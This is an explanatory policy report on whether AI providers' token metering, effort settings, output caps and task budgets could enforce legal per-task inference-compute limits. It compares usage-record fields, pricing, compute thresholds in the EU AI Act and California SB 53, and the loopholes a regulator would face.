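# Using AI providers' metering and caps on reasoning effort to enforce per-task compute limits

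## Reasoning tokens, inference compute and the idea of a per-task limit

Reasoning models generate pages of working text before they answer. The companies that sell them count this text, charge for it and give customers several ways to limit it. A per-task limit would be a legal rule on the same quantity, either a ceiling on the computing used for one task or a level at which duties begin. Current AI laws use a different measure, the computing used to build a model, although a growing share of what models can do comes from the computing they use while they run. Providers already have meters and caps for business reasons, so a regulator might hope to use them. How well that could work depends on how the models produce text and how the companies count it.

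### Tokens, requests and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short units that can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. The ratio varies with the language and the model, so two models can split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens.

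Most people use a model through a chat application, while software uses it through an application programming interface (API). An API request is one message from the customer's program to the provider's servers, containing settings and the text for the model to work on (the input tokens). The provider sends back one response, made of output tokens. A reasoning model also generates reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem down and tries out approaches to reach an answer. OpenAI hides these from API customers but bills them as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developers' guide from mid-2026, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens, so the visible answer was about a seventh of the output.

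One request is often a small part of a task. An agent is a model working in a loop with tools. The agent's software sends the model a request, and the model returns either a final answer or a call for an action, such as reading a file or running a test. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the history and sends a new request, repeating this until a response contains no call. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot coding assistant, each pass is exactly one API call and includes the full history so far. Anthropic's documentation for agent developers gives two or three passes as typical for a question about which files a folder holds, and dozens of tool calls for reworking a login module and updating the tests. A rule about "one task" therefore has to specify whether it means the request, which the provider handles as a unit, or the whole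 job, whose beginning and end may be clear only to the customer.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, as opposed to when it is trained. Engineers measure both kinds in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A given model uses roughly the same number of operations for each token, so a response ten times as long needs about ten times the computation. Larger models use more operations per token. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that a single inference takes far less computation than a training run, though the total across all of a popular model's users can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. A per-task limit restricts the computation used for one job but does not cap that total.

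### Why more thinking can improve an answer

A model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. A model that has to answer immediately does very little computation before answering. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it build on earlier results, detect a mistake or drop a failing approach, without any change to its parameters (the numbers set during training).

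Longer reasoning is only one way to use more compute on a task. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes it from parallel scaling, in which the model answers the same question many times and a vote or a checking program picks the final answer, and from sequential scaling, in which the model improves a draft over several rounds. A customer can do parallel and sequential scaling through a series of ordinary requests that each look small, so a cap on a task's total compute has to account for both.

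In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models, with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning problems, generating over 30 billion tokens. For a given type of model, the best achievable performance rose steadily with the compute budget, but the best strategy depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), however, reports that the gains usually last only for the task at hand, that extra computation can become redundant or unstable, and that elaborate search procedures can run much more slowly than simple ones for little benefit. The two findings are compatible, since the first describes the best method at each budget, and any one method can still stop improving as the budget grows.

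### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers chose training compute because it tracks capability fairly well, developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to cross it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using such a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, likewise argues that models above the threshold should be tested for dangerous capabilities and restricted only on the basis of the results.

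The European Union's AI Act puts its line at 10^25 operations. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds that figure counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise, and so as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on these duties, lets developers work out the figure from their hardware (number of chips × time × peak speed × average utilisation) or from the model's design. For many large models the second method comes down to

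training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Estimates may be off by 30%.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained using more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). California used the same threshold to define a "frontier model" in SB 53, enacted that September (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold. Developers of frontier models must publish transparency reports and report critical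 safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

### How inference scaling weakens the thresholds

All three figures are based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. If a developer or customer can get the same improvement by using more compute at inference, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it.

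According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), using ten times more inference compute on a task can, at current margins, improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training would. Pre-training is the main and most expensive stage of training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure, might perform at the level of a 10^27 model by using 10,000 times more inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) is more cautious and gives one exchange rate between inference and pre-training compute for most abilities and another for mathematics and programming.

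| Estimate | Extra inference compute | Comparable increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, general rate | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Ord, illustration | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most abilities | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times, then a plateau |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Ord's general rate and both of Pistillo and Villalobos's rates come from the same 2023 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, so they are not independent measurements. The analysis predates reasoning models, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the exact rates are too uncertain to write into a statute.

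Ord accepts that present techniques often reach a plateau where more computation doesn't help, and that getting past it takes serious research. Companies have been doing that research. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Tasks gain most from extra computation when a program or proof-checker can verify the answers, because a system can then try thousands of times and keep the one success. A per-task limit would therefore affect mathematics and software most, including much legitimate work, and might change little elsewhere.

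Ord also describes the case that a per-task limit would suit best. Very high inference spending is costly across a whole business but affordable for a handful of important questions, where someone might scale up by a factor of 100,000. A person seeking help with a biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, so spending at that level makes more models capable enough to be dangerous in that person's hands.

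Pistillo and Villalobos would fix the thresholds by counting inference compute towards them. If a developer uses far more compute per request than is normal for a model of that size, the regulator would convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the model's total. Their example is a model trained with 10^24 operations, whose normal inference compute they put at about 10^11 operations per request. They add an excess worth two orders of magnitude of training compute, which brings the model to 10^26 operations, above the EU threshold. They miscount the increase in inference compute, from 10^11 to 10^15 operations, as three orders of magnitude instead of four, but the baseline is a bigger problem. At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^24 operations will train a model of about 90 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per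 parameter for each token, so 10^11 operations is enough for roughly one token. An ordinary reply of a thousand tokens would be three orders of magnitude above "normal", even without any reasoning. A workable rule would need a baseline based on real responses.

The two authors also raise doubts. Heavy inference makes every use of a model more expensive, so developers may not much want to avoid a threshold this way. And because the savings in mathematics and code are so large, a regulator would have to monitor much smaller models, and hundreds of these already exceeded 10^23 operations at the end of 2024. Ord would keep the thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still combine heavy training with heavy inference. He suggests either a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have specially prepared for long reasoning, or capability tests that assume a large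 inference budget.

### What a per-task limit could be

All these fixes attach duties to a model and its developer, whereas a per-task limit would apply to a particular piece of work. Such a limit could take three quite different forms.

A ceiling would forbid anyone from using more than a set amount of compute on one task. The provider's system would have to stop the model partway through or refuse the next request, and a regulator would have to choose a limit for tasks that differ enormously in how much compute they use. Ord gives the example of a hard mathematics problem that receives 1,000 times as much compute as a simpler one.

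A trigger would let a task continue but impose duties once its compute use passed a certain level. The provider might have to verify the customer's identity, keep records or run additional safety checks. Training thresholds already work this way, since neither the AI Act nor SB 53 forbids a company to train a bigger model. A trigger requires an accurate count of the compute used, and that count must be live if the duty is to apply before the task is finished.

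The mildest form of per-task limit is a duty to declare compute. Someone would have to state a budget before the task or the total used afterwards, but nothing would stop the work. The declaration is useful only if an outsider can check it.

No law in the available comparisons contains any of the three. In *Beyond Training*, a September survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, Ansari (2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The sample is small and omits SB 53, but that Californian law's definition of a frontier model has no inference figure either. Two European documents do touch on inference compute, though neither limits how much a customer's task may use. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including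 discarded samples, as training compute. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take account of inference compute. California could revise its definition, since its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and must consider whether outsiders could verify the result.

Commercial systems for metering and capping inference are much more developed than the law. Providers count tokens on every request, cut off responses at a length the customer chooses, and limit how much an account can use. Of the twenty mechanisms for governing inference that Ansari examined, fifteen use technology that a major provider already runs in production, although Ansari stresses that this holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. Companies built these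 systems to get paid and to keep their servers from overloading. A customer who reaches a commercial cap can often buy more or go to a competitor, and the provider loses nothing by it. A legal limit would have to hold against customers, and sometimes providers, who would rather exceed it. It is an open question whether systems designed for billing can do that.

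## What providers count on each request, and how it relates to compute

Every request to a commercial model produces a usage record, a short list of token counts that the provider returns with the answer and uses to calculate the charge. Any legal limit that relied on the billing system would depend on these records. But such a limit is meant to restrict computation, and converting token counts into computation takes information that customers and regulators mostly don't have.

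### The usage record

A customer can count a prompt's tokens before sending it, using a function described in Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Images and audio count at fixed rates, such as 258 tokens for a small image and 32 for a second of audio. Nobody can count output tokens in advance, because their number depends on the model's reasoning, so those counts arrive with the response.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return much the same information under different names.

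| Quantity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | `input_tokens`, including cached text | `input_tokens`, excluding cached text | `prompt_token_count` |
| Cached input | `cached_tokens` | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cached_content_token_count` |
| Output | `output_tokens`, including reasoning | `output_tokens`, including reasoning | `candidates_token_count`, excluding reasoning |
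| Reasoning | `reasoning_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` | `thoughts_token_count` |

Cached input is text that the provider processed recently and whose results it stored. When a new request begins with the same text, such as a long document or the earlier part of a conversation, the provider reuses those results instead of recomputing them.

Providers' usage fields can have similar names but count different tokens. OpenAI includes cached text in its input count, according to a reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anthropic excludes it. In a sample run in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, one request has a 4,608-token prompt, but its `input_tokens` figure is only 1,062 because the other 3,546 tokens came from the cache. OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning in the output total, while Google's *Count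 tokens for Gemini models* defines output as excluding it. Suppose a statute capped "output tokens" at 1,000. A response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer would exceed the cap under OpenAI's count of 3,300 but not under Google's count of 300. The statute would have to define the quantity itself, for instance as all the tokens a model generates, and specify which fields each provider should add up.

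Customers of these three companies see how much reasoning they were billed for but not the full text, so they cannot check the count themselves. OpenAI can return an encrypted copy for the customer's software to send back with the next request. Anthropic returns either a summary or nothing, depending on a display setting, and Google offers summaries. All three bill the full hidden text at the output rate. In Anthropic's sample record, 312 of 348 output tokens were used for thinking, and the company warns that the billed count will not match the visible text. Most models available through the routing service OpenRouter do return their reasoning, according to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, so hiding it is a choice by particular companies.

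Providers can charge for the same reasoning twice. Anthropic charges for it as output when the model generates it, and again as input if it is still in the conversation when the customer sends the next message. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar charge for "thought signatures", encrypted versions of earlier reasoning that customers send back so that the model can continue that reasoning. The second charge reflects additional compute, because the model has to process the old reasoning again.

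Records can also have gaps. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite omitted the thinking count from jobs submitted in bulk, although every response carried a signature showing that the model had been thinking. Without the count, the user's software could no longer stop work at a set budget. This is one complaint about one model, and the same setup worked with two others. Still, a legal limit based on that count would have stopped working without alerting anyone. Customers' software also can't use Anthropic's thinking count to interrupt a response sent piece by piece, because the count comes only with the last piece.

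### From the record to the invoice

OpenAI works out a charge by applying a rate to each category of tokens and adding the results:

charge = (new input × input rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate).

The forum thread's example request has 500 tokens of new input, 2,000 of cached input, 3,000 of reasoning and 300 of visible answer. The table below prices those counts for one leading model from each company, using the standard rates for December 2026 from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The cached text is already in storage, so there is no storage charge. Real counts would differ between models, but using the same ones makes the bills easy to compare.

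| Item | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, 500 tokens | 0.40¢ | 0.40¢ | 0.15¢ |
| Cached input, 2,000 tokens | 0.08¢ | 0.04¢ | 0.03¢ |
| Reasoning, 3,000 tokens | 12.00¢ | 12.00¢ | 4.50¢ |
| Visible answer, 300 tokens | 1.20¢ | 1.20¢ | 0.45¢ |
| Total | 13.68¢ | 13.64¢ | 5.13¢ |

Reasoning accounts for about 88% of the bill in each case, and the visible answer for about 9%. A customer can pay for reasoning and get no answer if the response reaches its token limit before the reasoning ends.

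OpenAI uses the same method for its pro mode. The customer sends one request with the mode set to "pro", and the system does more model work before returning a single answer. OpenAI adds up the tokens from all that work and bills them at the model's standard rates. The mode is separate from the effort setting, which affects how much the model reasons within either mode. If pro mode used five times as many output tokens on the example request (an invented multiple), OpenAI would bill 16,500 output tokens instead of 3,300, and the output charge would rise from 13.2 to 66 cents. This helps with per-task limits because one total covers computation that a customer might otherwise spread over many requests. The total doesn't show how much came from parallel attempts and how much from longer reasoning, but enforcing a compute limit wouldn't require that breakdown.

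Token counts are a better guide to computation than the amount billed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges half the standard rate for batch work that can wait, twice the standard rate for its fast mode and three times for its "ultrafast" mode, so a million output tokens can cost anything from $20 to $120. The $120 price will double on 1 March 2027. Google Cloud's price for Gemini 4 Carbon output rose from $10 to $20 per million tokens on 1 December 2026 because a promotion had ended.

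Some invoices contain no token counts. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic converts the usage into "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each, which appear as a single line on the cloud bill, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic applies negotiated discounts by reporting fewer units, so nobody can work back from units to tokens without knowing the contract, and a regulator would need the usage records.

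### Parallel attempts, subagents and tools

Providers record all the billable work their models do, but often split it across several records. Ten attempts at one question produce ten records, and an agent that makes thirty requests produces thirty. OpenAI's customers can link a request to an earlier one by giving the earlier response's identifier, but they can also resend the whole history without the link, and the model works from the same text either way.

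Subagents are additional instances of a model that a lead agent sets to work on parts of a job. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand of them. If subagents run in the customer's own software, their requests look like any others. But for Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts both the agent and the model, Anthropic bills all the tokens a session consumes, plus 8 cents for each hour it runs. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents, including the hourly fee. A session total is much closer to a measure of one task than the record of a single request is. However, it is available only for customers who choose that service, and they can divide a job between sessions.

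Token counts cover only part of a tool's use. Each tool's description, the model's call and the returned result all pass through the model, so they count as tokens. Anthropic's standard set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request before the model uses any of them. Providers measure the tool's own work separately. Anthropic counts web searches individually and charges $10 per thousand. It usually measures code execution by time, at 5 cents an hour for each container (an isolated workspace on its servers) after a free allowance. OpenAI prices its containers by memory and time, from 3 cents to $1.92 for twenty minutes.

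When a tool runs on the customer's own machine, the provider receives only the text that the customer's software sends back. An agent could use a one-line command to start a large simulation or call another company's model, and the usage record would show a few dozen tokens.

The companies also bill for search results differently. OpenAI and Anthropic generally bill the web text that a search feeds to the model as input, and Google Cloud doesn't charge for it. For two older models, OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 input tokens per search, a pricing convention that doesn't reflect how much text the search returns.

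### Converting tokens into operations

To compare a task with a limit expressed in operations, a regulator needs a conversion. The usual approximation is

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter performs for every token. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the active number can be far below the total.

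For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a task of one million tokens, the calculation is

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 operations.

Google Cloud gives the maximum length of a Gemini 4 response as a million tokens, which is a lot for one task. It would still take 50 million such responses to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations. A per-task limit would therefore need to be many orders of magnitude below the figures now in law.

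The formula applies to input as well as output, because the number of operations per token is about the same for both. All three models in the invoice table cost five times as much per token of output as per token of new input, partly because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its output one token at a time, which uses the chips much less efficiently. In the invoice example, the model takes in 500 new tokens and generates 3,300, so with 100 billion active parameters it would perform about 7.6 × 10^14 operations.

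### Sources of error

The biggest unknown for an outsider is model size, which the leading companies generally keep secret. If someone knew only that a model had between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, every compute estimate would span a tenfold range. Prices don't settle the question. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, which could be due to a smaller model, cheaper hardware or a thinner profit margin. One product can also involve several models. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, an older Opus model may answer it instead. A regulator could require providers to confidentially report each model's operations per token, then multiply that figure by the model's token counts.

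Caching can cause an even larger error in the records of agents. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, makes 30 requests, and adds 2,000 tokens to the history after each one. Every request contains the full history, so the input adds up to 1.17 million tokens. With perfect caching, the model processes only 68,000 of them from scratch. Using the full input count in the formula would therefore overestimate the compute for processing input by a factor of about 17. Providers list cached tokens separately in their usage records, which makes it possible to correct this error.

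Cached tokens still cost something, especially in long contexts. For each token it generates, a model's attention mechanism compares that token with the earlier text, whether or not that text came from the cache, and the simple formula leaves this work out. In a conventional design it comes to about

4 × layers × width × context length

operations per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token internally. A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 100 billion parameters. At a context of roughly 61,000 tokens, its attention work matches the 2 × 10^11 operations per token that the simple formula gives, and at 900,000 tokens it is nearly 15 times as large. Many recent models use cheaper forms of attention, so their figures should be lower, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Prices reflect the extra work unevenly. Anthropic charges the same rate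 per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google Cloud doubles the input price and raises the output price by half once the prompt passes 200,000 tokens.

Providers' usage records leave out some computation. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up responses, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, discarding those it rejects. The discarded tokens take computation but don't add to the output. Providers also do some work they choose not to charge for. Anthropic doesn't charge for writing its summaries of hidden reasoning. Google Cloud doesn't charge for most failed requests, however far the model got, but since 13 November 2026 it has charged for Gemini 4 responses that had passed 32,000 tokens when the request timed out.

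Differences between tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, matter mainly for comparisons between companies. If one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, the second takes 30% more steps to process the same text. The formula handles this correctly, since each step uses computation. But a uniform token limit would let customers of the first model process more text.

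A provider knows its models' designs and could correct for most of these errors, but an outsider with only usage records could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That is far more than the 30% margin the European Commission allows for estimates of training compute.

### Energy, difficulty and danger

The meter is exact only for the number of billed tokens, assuming the provider counts honestly. Anthropic calls `output_tokens` the authoritative total for billing and supplies the thinking figure only as an informational breakdown. Token counts give a rough estimate of compute, with the errors described above.

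The energy used by a single request depends on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling at the same time, because providers run many customers' requests together on the same chips. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 works up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. A common way to get that kind of speed is to serve fewer requests at once, which uses more energy per token but doesn't change the token count.

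Token counts are also a poor guide to how difficult a task is. Models tend to think longer about harder problems, but a customer can change the count for the same problem by choosing another effort level or adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to the message. The way the system processes the input can affect the count even more. Google estimates that a one-hour recorded lecture takes about 1.08 million tokens when the system feeds the whole video to the model, and about 108,000 when the model loads only the parts it needs to answer the question.

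An answer's danger has even less to do with its length. A mathematical proof can take millions of tokens and harm nobody, while a short reply might give a missing step to someone making a pathogen. Ord was concerned about models that can produce such a reply only by using a lot of compute. A token limit would make no difference for a model that can already produce it with little compute. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.2 instead depend on the subject of the request, and can block it or send it to a less capable model however few tokens the answer would take.

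## Effort settings, advisory budgets and hard limits

The controls customers can place on a model's work differ most in what happens when the model reaches the chosen amount. An effort setting specifies no amount, so it never stops the model, however many tokens it generates. An advisory budget gives the model a token allowance that it tries to stay within but can exceed. The provider's system enforces hard token limits and session spend caps from outside the model, by cutting off the response or holding back the next request. A legal ceiling would need to be enforced this way across a whole task, and most available controls either are not enforced or do not cover a whole task.

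### Effort settings

An effort setting is a word, such as "low" or "high", that the customer sends with a request. The choices vary by company and by model.

| Company | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; some models support fewer | Varies; medium for GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High; medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
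| Google | minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh; no model listed has all five | Varies; medium for Gemini 4 Carbon, high for Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

Google's new xhigh level is available for Gemini 4 Hydrogen through the company's main API but not yet through Firebase, its toolkit for app developers, according to Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon, which followed six days later, has four levels, according to Levytam's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (2026). GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) reports that ordinary users of the Gemini app can also choose between low, medium and high, which replaced a single "Extended Thinking" option in October.

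Within an effort level, the model still adjusts how much it thinks to suit the task. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones at every setting. Anthropic says its model skips thinking on simple tasks at the low level, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at max, with no constraint on depth.

Anthropic's *Effort* explains that the effort setting affects every output token, including tool calls as well as hidden reasoning, and that at lower levels a model tends to combine operations and make fewer calls. Lowering an agent's effort can therefore reduce the number of requests as well as the length of each one. It doesn't necessarily shorten the visible answer. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic advises customers who want shorter ones to ask for them in the prompt.

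### Tokens used at each level

Published measurements for the newest models are scarce. *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026) reports a small test by ngrok, which resells access to the model. ngrok gave Carbon a short, buggy program five times at each effort level. The program was supposed to limit how often a client could call a service, but it reset its clock on every call, so a busy client would use up its first allowance and never get another.

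| Thinking level | Thinking tokens | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.11–0.12¢ |
| Medium | 222–485 | 0.33–0.60¢ |
| High | 2,723–3,545 | 2.8–3.7¢ |

Carbon found the bug in all 15 runs. Its answers at high effort cost about 28 times as much on average as those at low effort and were no more correct. These costs predate December's price rise. Customers can't turn off Carbon's thinking, but at low effort the model used no thinking tokens on this problem.

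The effort levels clearly changed how much the model thought. Even the longest medium run used less than a fifth as many thinking tokens as the shortest high run. But the count also varied between identical requests, and one medium run used more than twice as many tokens as another. Fifteen runs on one easy bug can't show how much Carbon would use at high effort on a hard problem. The figure could be far larger, since customers pay for high effort so that the model can keep going on difficult problems.

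### A ceiling on effort levels

A law that allowed "no more than high effort" on a task would not set a fixed limit on compute, though compliance would be easy to check because the effort level is a field in the request. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and describes high as spending as many tokens as the task needs. The law would therefore permit a few thousand tokens for ngrok's bug and perhaps hundreds of thousands for a long proof.

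The meaning of a level also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and the company tells customers to run new tests instead of carrying over their old settings. Claude Opus 4.7 follows its levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium. A provider that wanted to evade the law could go further and rename its "xhigh" level "high". The regulator would have to define the level by measured token use on a standard set of tasks, and repeat the measurement for every new model.

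The capability available at each effort level changes between models too. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. An effort ceiling chosen to limit last year's models could therefore allow this year's to perform well above the level that worried the regulator.

Customers can also get more thinking without changing the effort level. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic suggests that customers who must keep effort low tell the model in the prompt that the task involves multistep reasoning and that it should think carefully. Prompt wording can increase or reduce thinking, though less reliably than the setting. A customer could also send the same question many times at the permitted level, or give parts of it to subagents. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to its Agent SDK (a package for running agents inside the customer's own software),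 explains that each subagent can have its own effort level. A task may therefore not have a single level to regulate.

The law would also take little away from customers of the strongest models. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability by the high effort setting, and the gains above that are uneven. Anthropic recommends max only for testing the limits of a model's ability and for the rare task where time and tokens don't matter. It describes max as having no constraints on token use, so banning that level would at least remove the one setting that is openly unlimited, but the remaining levels would still have no numerical limits.

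A gentler scheme might lower the effort level as a task uses up its allowance, but on some models changing the level takes extra computation. The effort level is part of the text the model processes, so changing it can make cached results unusable. In a sample conversation from Anthropic, switching from high to medium effort forced the system to reprocess 3,546 cached tokens. Newer models accept an effort change attached to a single message, which preserves the cache.

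### From thinking budgets to adaptive thinking

Customers used to be able to specify the amount of thinking as a number. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig*, the documentation for a third-party programming library, gives the ranges for Google's Gemini 2.5 models as 128 to 32,768 thinking tokens for Pro and 0 to 24,576 for Flash. Entering −1 left the amount to the model. Anthropic had a similar parameter, `budget_tokens`, which Claude Opus 4.5 accepts alongside an effort level.

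Google replaced numeric budgets with named levels when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees. Google Cloud presents the change as a simplification. The old parameter kept working for a while, though *reasoning effort*, a documentation page for the widely used LangChain library, lists it as deprecated for Gemini 3 and later. That changed with Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026. According to Firerun, a request that sets a numeric budget for Hydrogen now returns an error.

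Anthropic made the same move with what it calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether and how much to think on each request. Customers can't set a token budget for that thinking, and on Opus 5.5 they can't switch it off. This works better than a fixed budget for work that mixes easy and hard requests, because a budget large enough for the hardest would be far too large for the rest.

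The change made costs harder to predict. A customer with a numeric budget could restrict thinking separately from the answer. Now the only firm limit covers thinking and the answer together, so a customer who sets it low enough to restrict the thinking may also lose the answer. Providers can also change how much a model thinks by changing the default level. An app that never specified a level got medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash and gets high on Hydrogen. No error message appears, and Firerun notes that the developer would find out from slower replies and a larger bill. Anthropic's default moved the other way, from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5.

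The old parameter would have been a convenient starting point for a regulator because it let customers state in tokens how much reasoning they intended. But a law drafted around it in early 2025 would already refer to a setting that Google's newest models reject.

### Hard token limits

The firmest control on a single response is the maximum number of output tokens. OpenAI and Google call the parameter `max_output_tokens`, and Anthropic calls it `max_tokens`. The limit covers both reasoning and the visible answer, and OpenAI also counts hidden formatting tokens. When the count reaches the limit, the provider's system stops the model, even if the response is unfinished. Anthropic states that Claude never generates past the limit.

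Google describes the limit as a cutoff that the infrastructure enforces without changing how the model allocates its thinking. Because the model doesn't plan a shorter answer to fit the limit, it can use the whole allowance on reasoning and be cut off before it writes any of the answer. The customer then receives a response marked "incomplete", with no visible text, and still pays for the input and all the reasoning.

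OpenAI recommends that new customers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price, a response that used all of them on reasoning would cost $1 plus the cost of the input and contain no answer. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Google suggests a limit of at least 32,768 tokens, according to ngrok. Both companies are in effect advising customers to set the limit well above expected use, so that it protects against runaway responses. A legal limit set close to normal use would produce many truncated or empty answers after the provider had already done the computation, and customers would probably try again.

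Hard limits apply only to output, so they can leave most of a request's computation unrestricted. In the approximation from the previous section, a model needs about as much computation to read a new token as to write one. If a request has 900,000 tokens of new input and an output limit of 1,000, reading the input would therefore take about 900 times as much computation as writing the full output, even before counting the extra attention work that long contexts need.

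The more serious gap is that each request has its own limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can generate at most 128,000 output tokens in one response, while Anthropic recommends xhigh effort for agent tasks that run for more than half an hour with token budgets in the millions. A task that generates two million output tokens needs at least 16 requests, because

2,000,000 ÷ 128,000 = 15.6.

Each of those requests could stay within its limit, and the limits would not restrict the total. In practice an agent would make many more than 16 requests, most of them short. If a regulator lowered the maximum to 32,000 tokens per request, the same task would need at least 63 requests. That would inconvenience anyone who wanted one long answer, but an agent could continue its loop much as before.

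A customer can restrict the total by also limiting the number of requests, since

total output ≤ number of requests × limit per request.

Anthropic's Agent SDK has a setting, `max_turns`, that caps the number of rounds in which the model calls a tool. By default there is no cap. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs failing tests in four turns, three with tool calls and a final one with only text. A cap of two would have stopped it before it edited the file. A cap of 50 tool rounds, with 128,000 tokens allowed in each, is a very loose bound, since it would permit about 6.4 million output tokens in the main loop. The count restarts if the customer's next message is already waiting when the loop reaches its cap. The check runs in the customer's software, so the customer can remove it.

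The maximum output can depend on which provider or reseller the customer uses to reach the model. Google Cloud allows up to a million tokens per response from Carbon, but ngrok returns at most 65,536 because it doesn't accept the type of background request that Google uses for longer outputs.

### Advisory budgets

Anthropic's task budgets cover the whole agent loop, which a hard token limit doesn't, but they depend on the model keeping to them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes them as of mid-2026, when the company was testing them on four models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The customer sets a token budget for the task, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the text the model reads. As the count falls, the model prioritises and tries to finish in an orderly way, for instance by summarising its findings so far.

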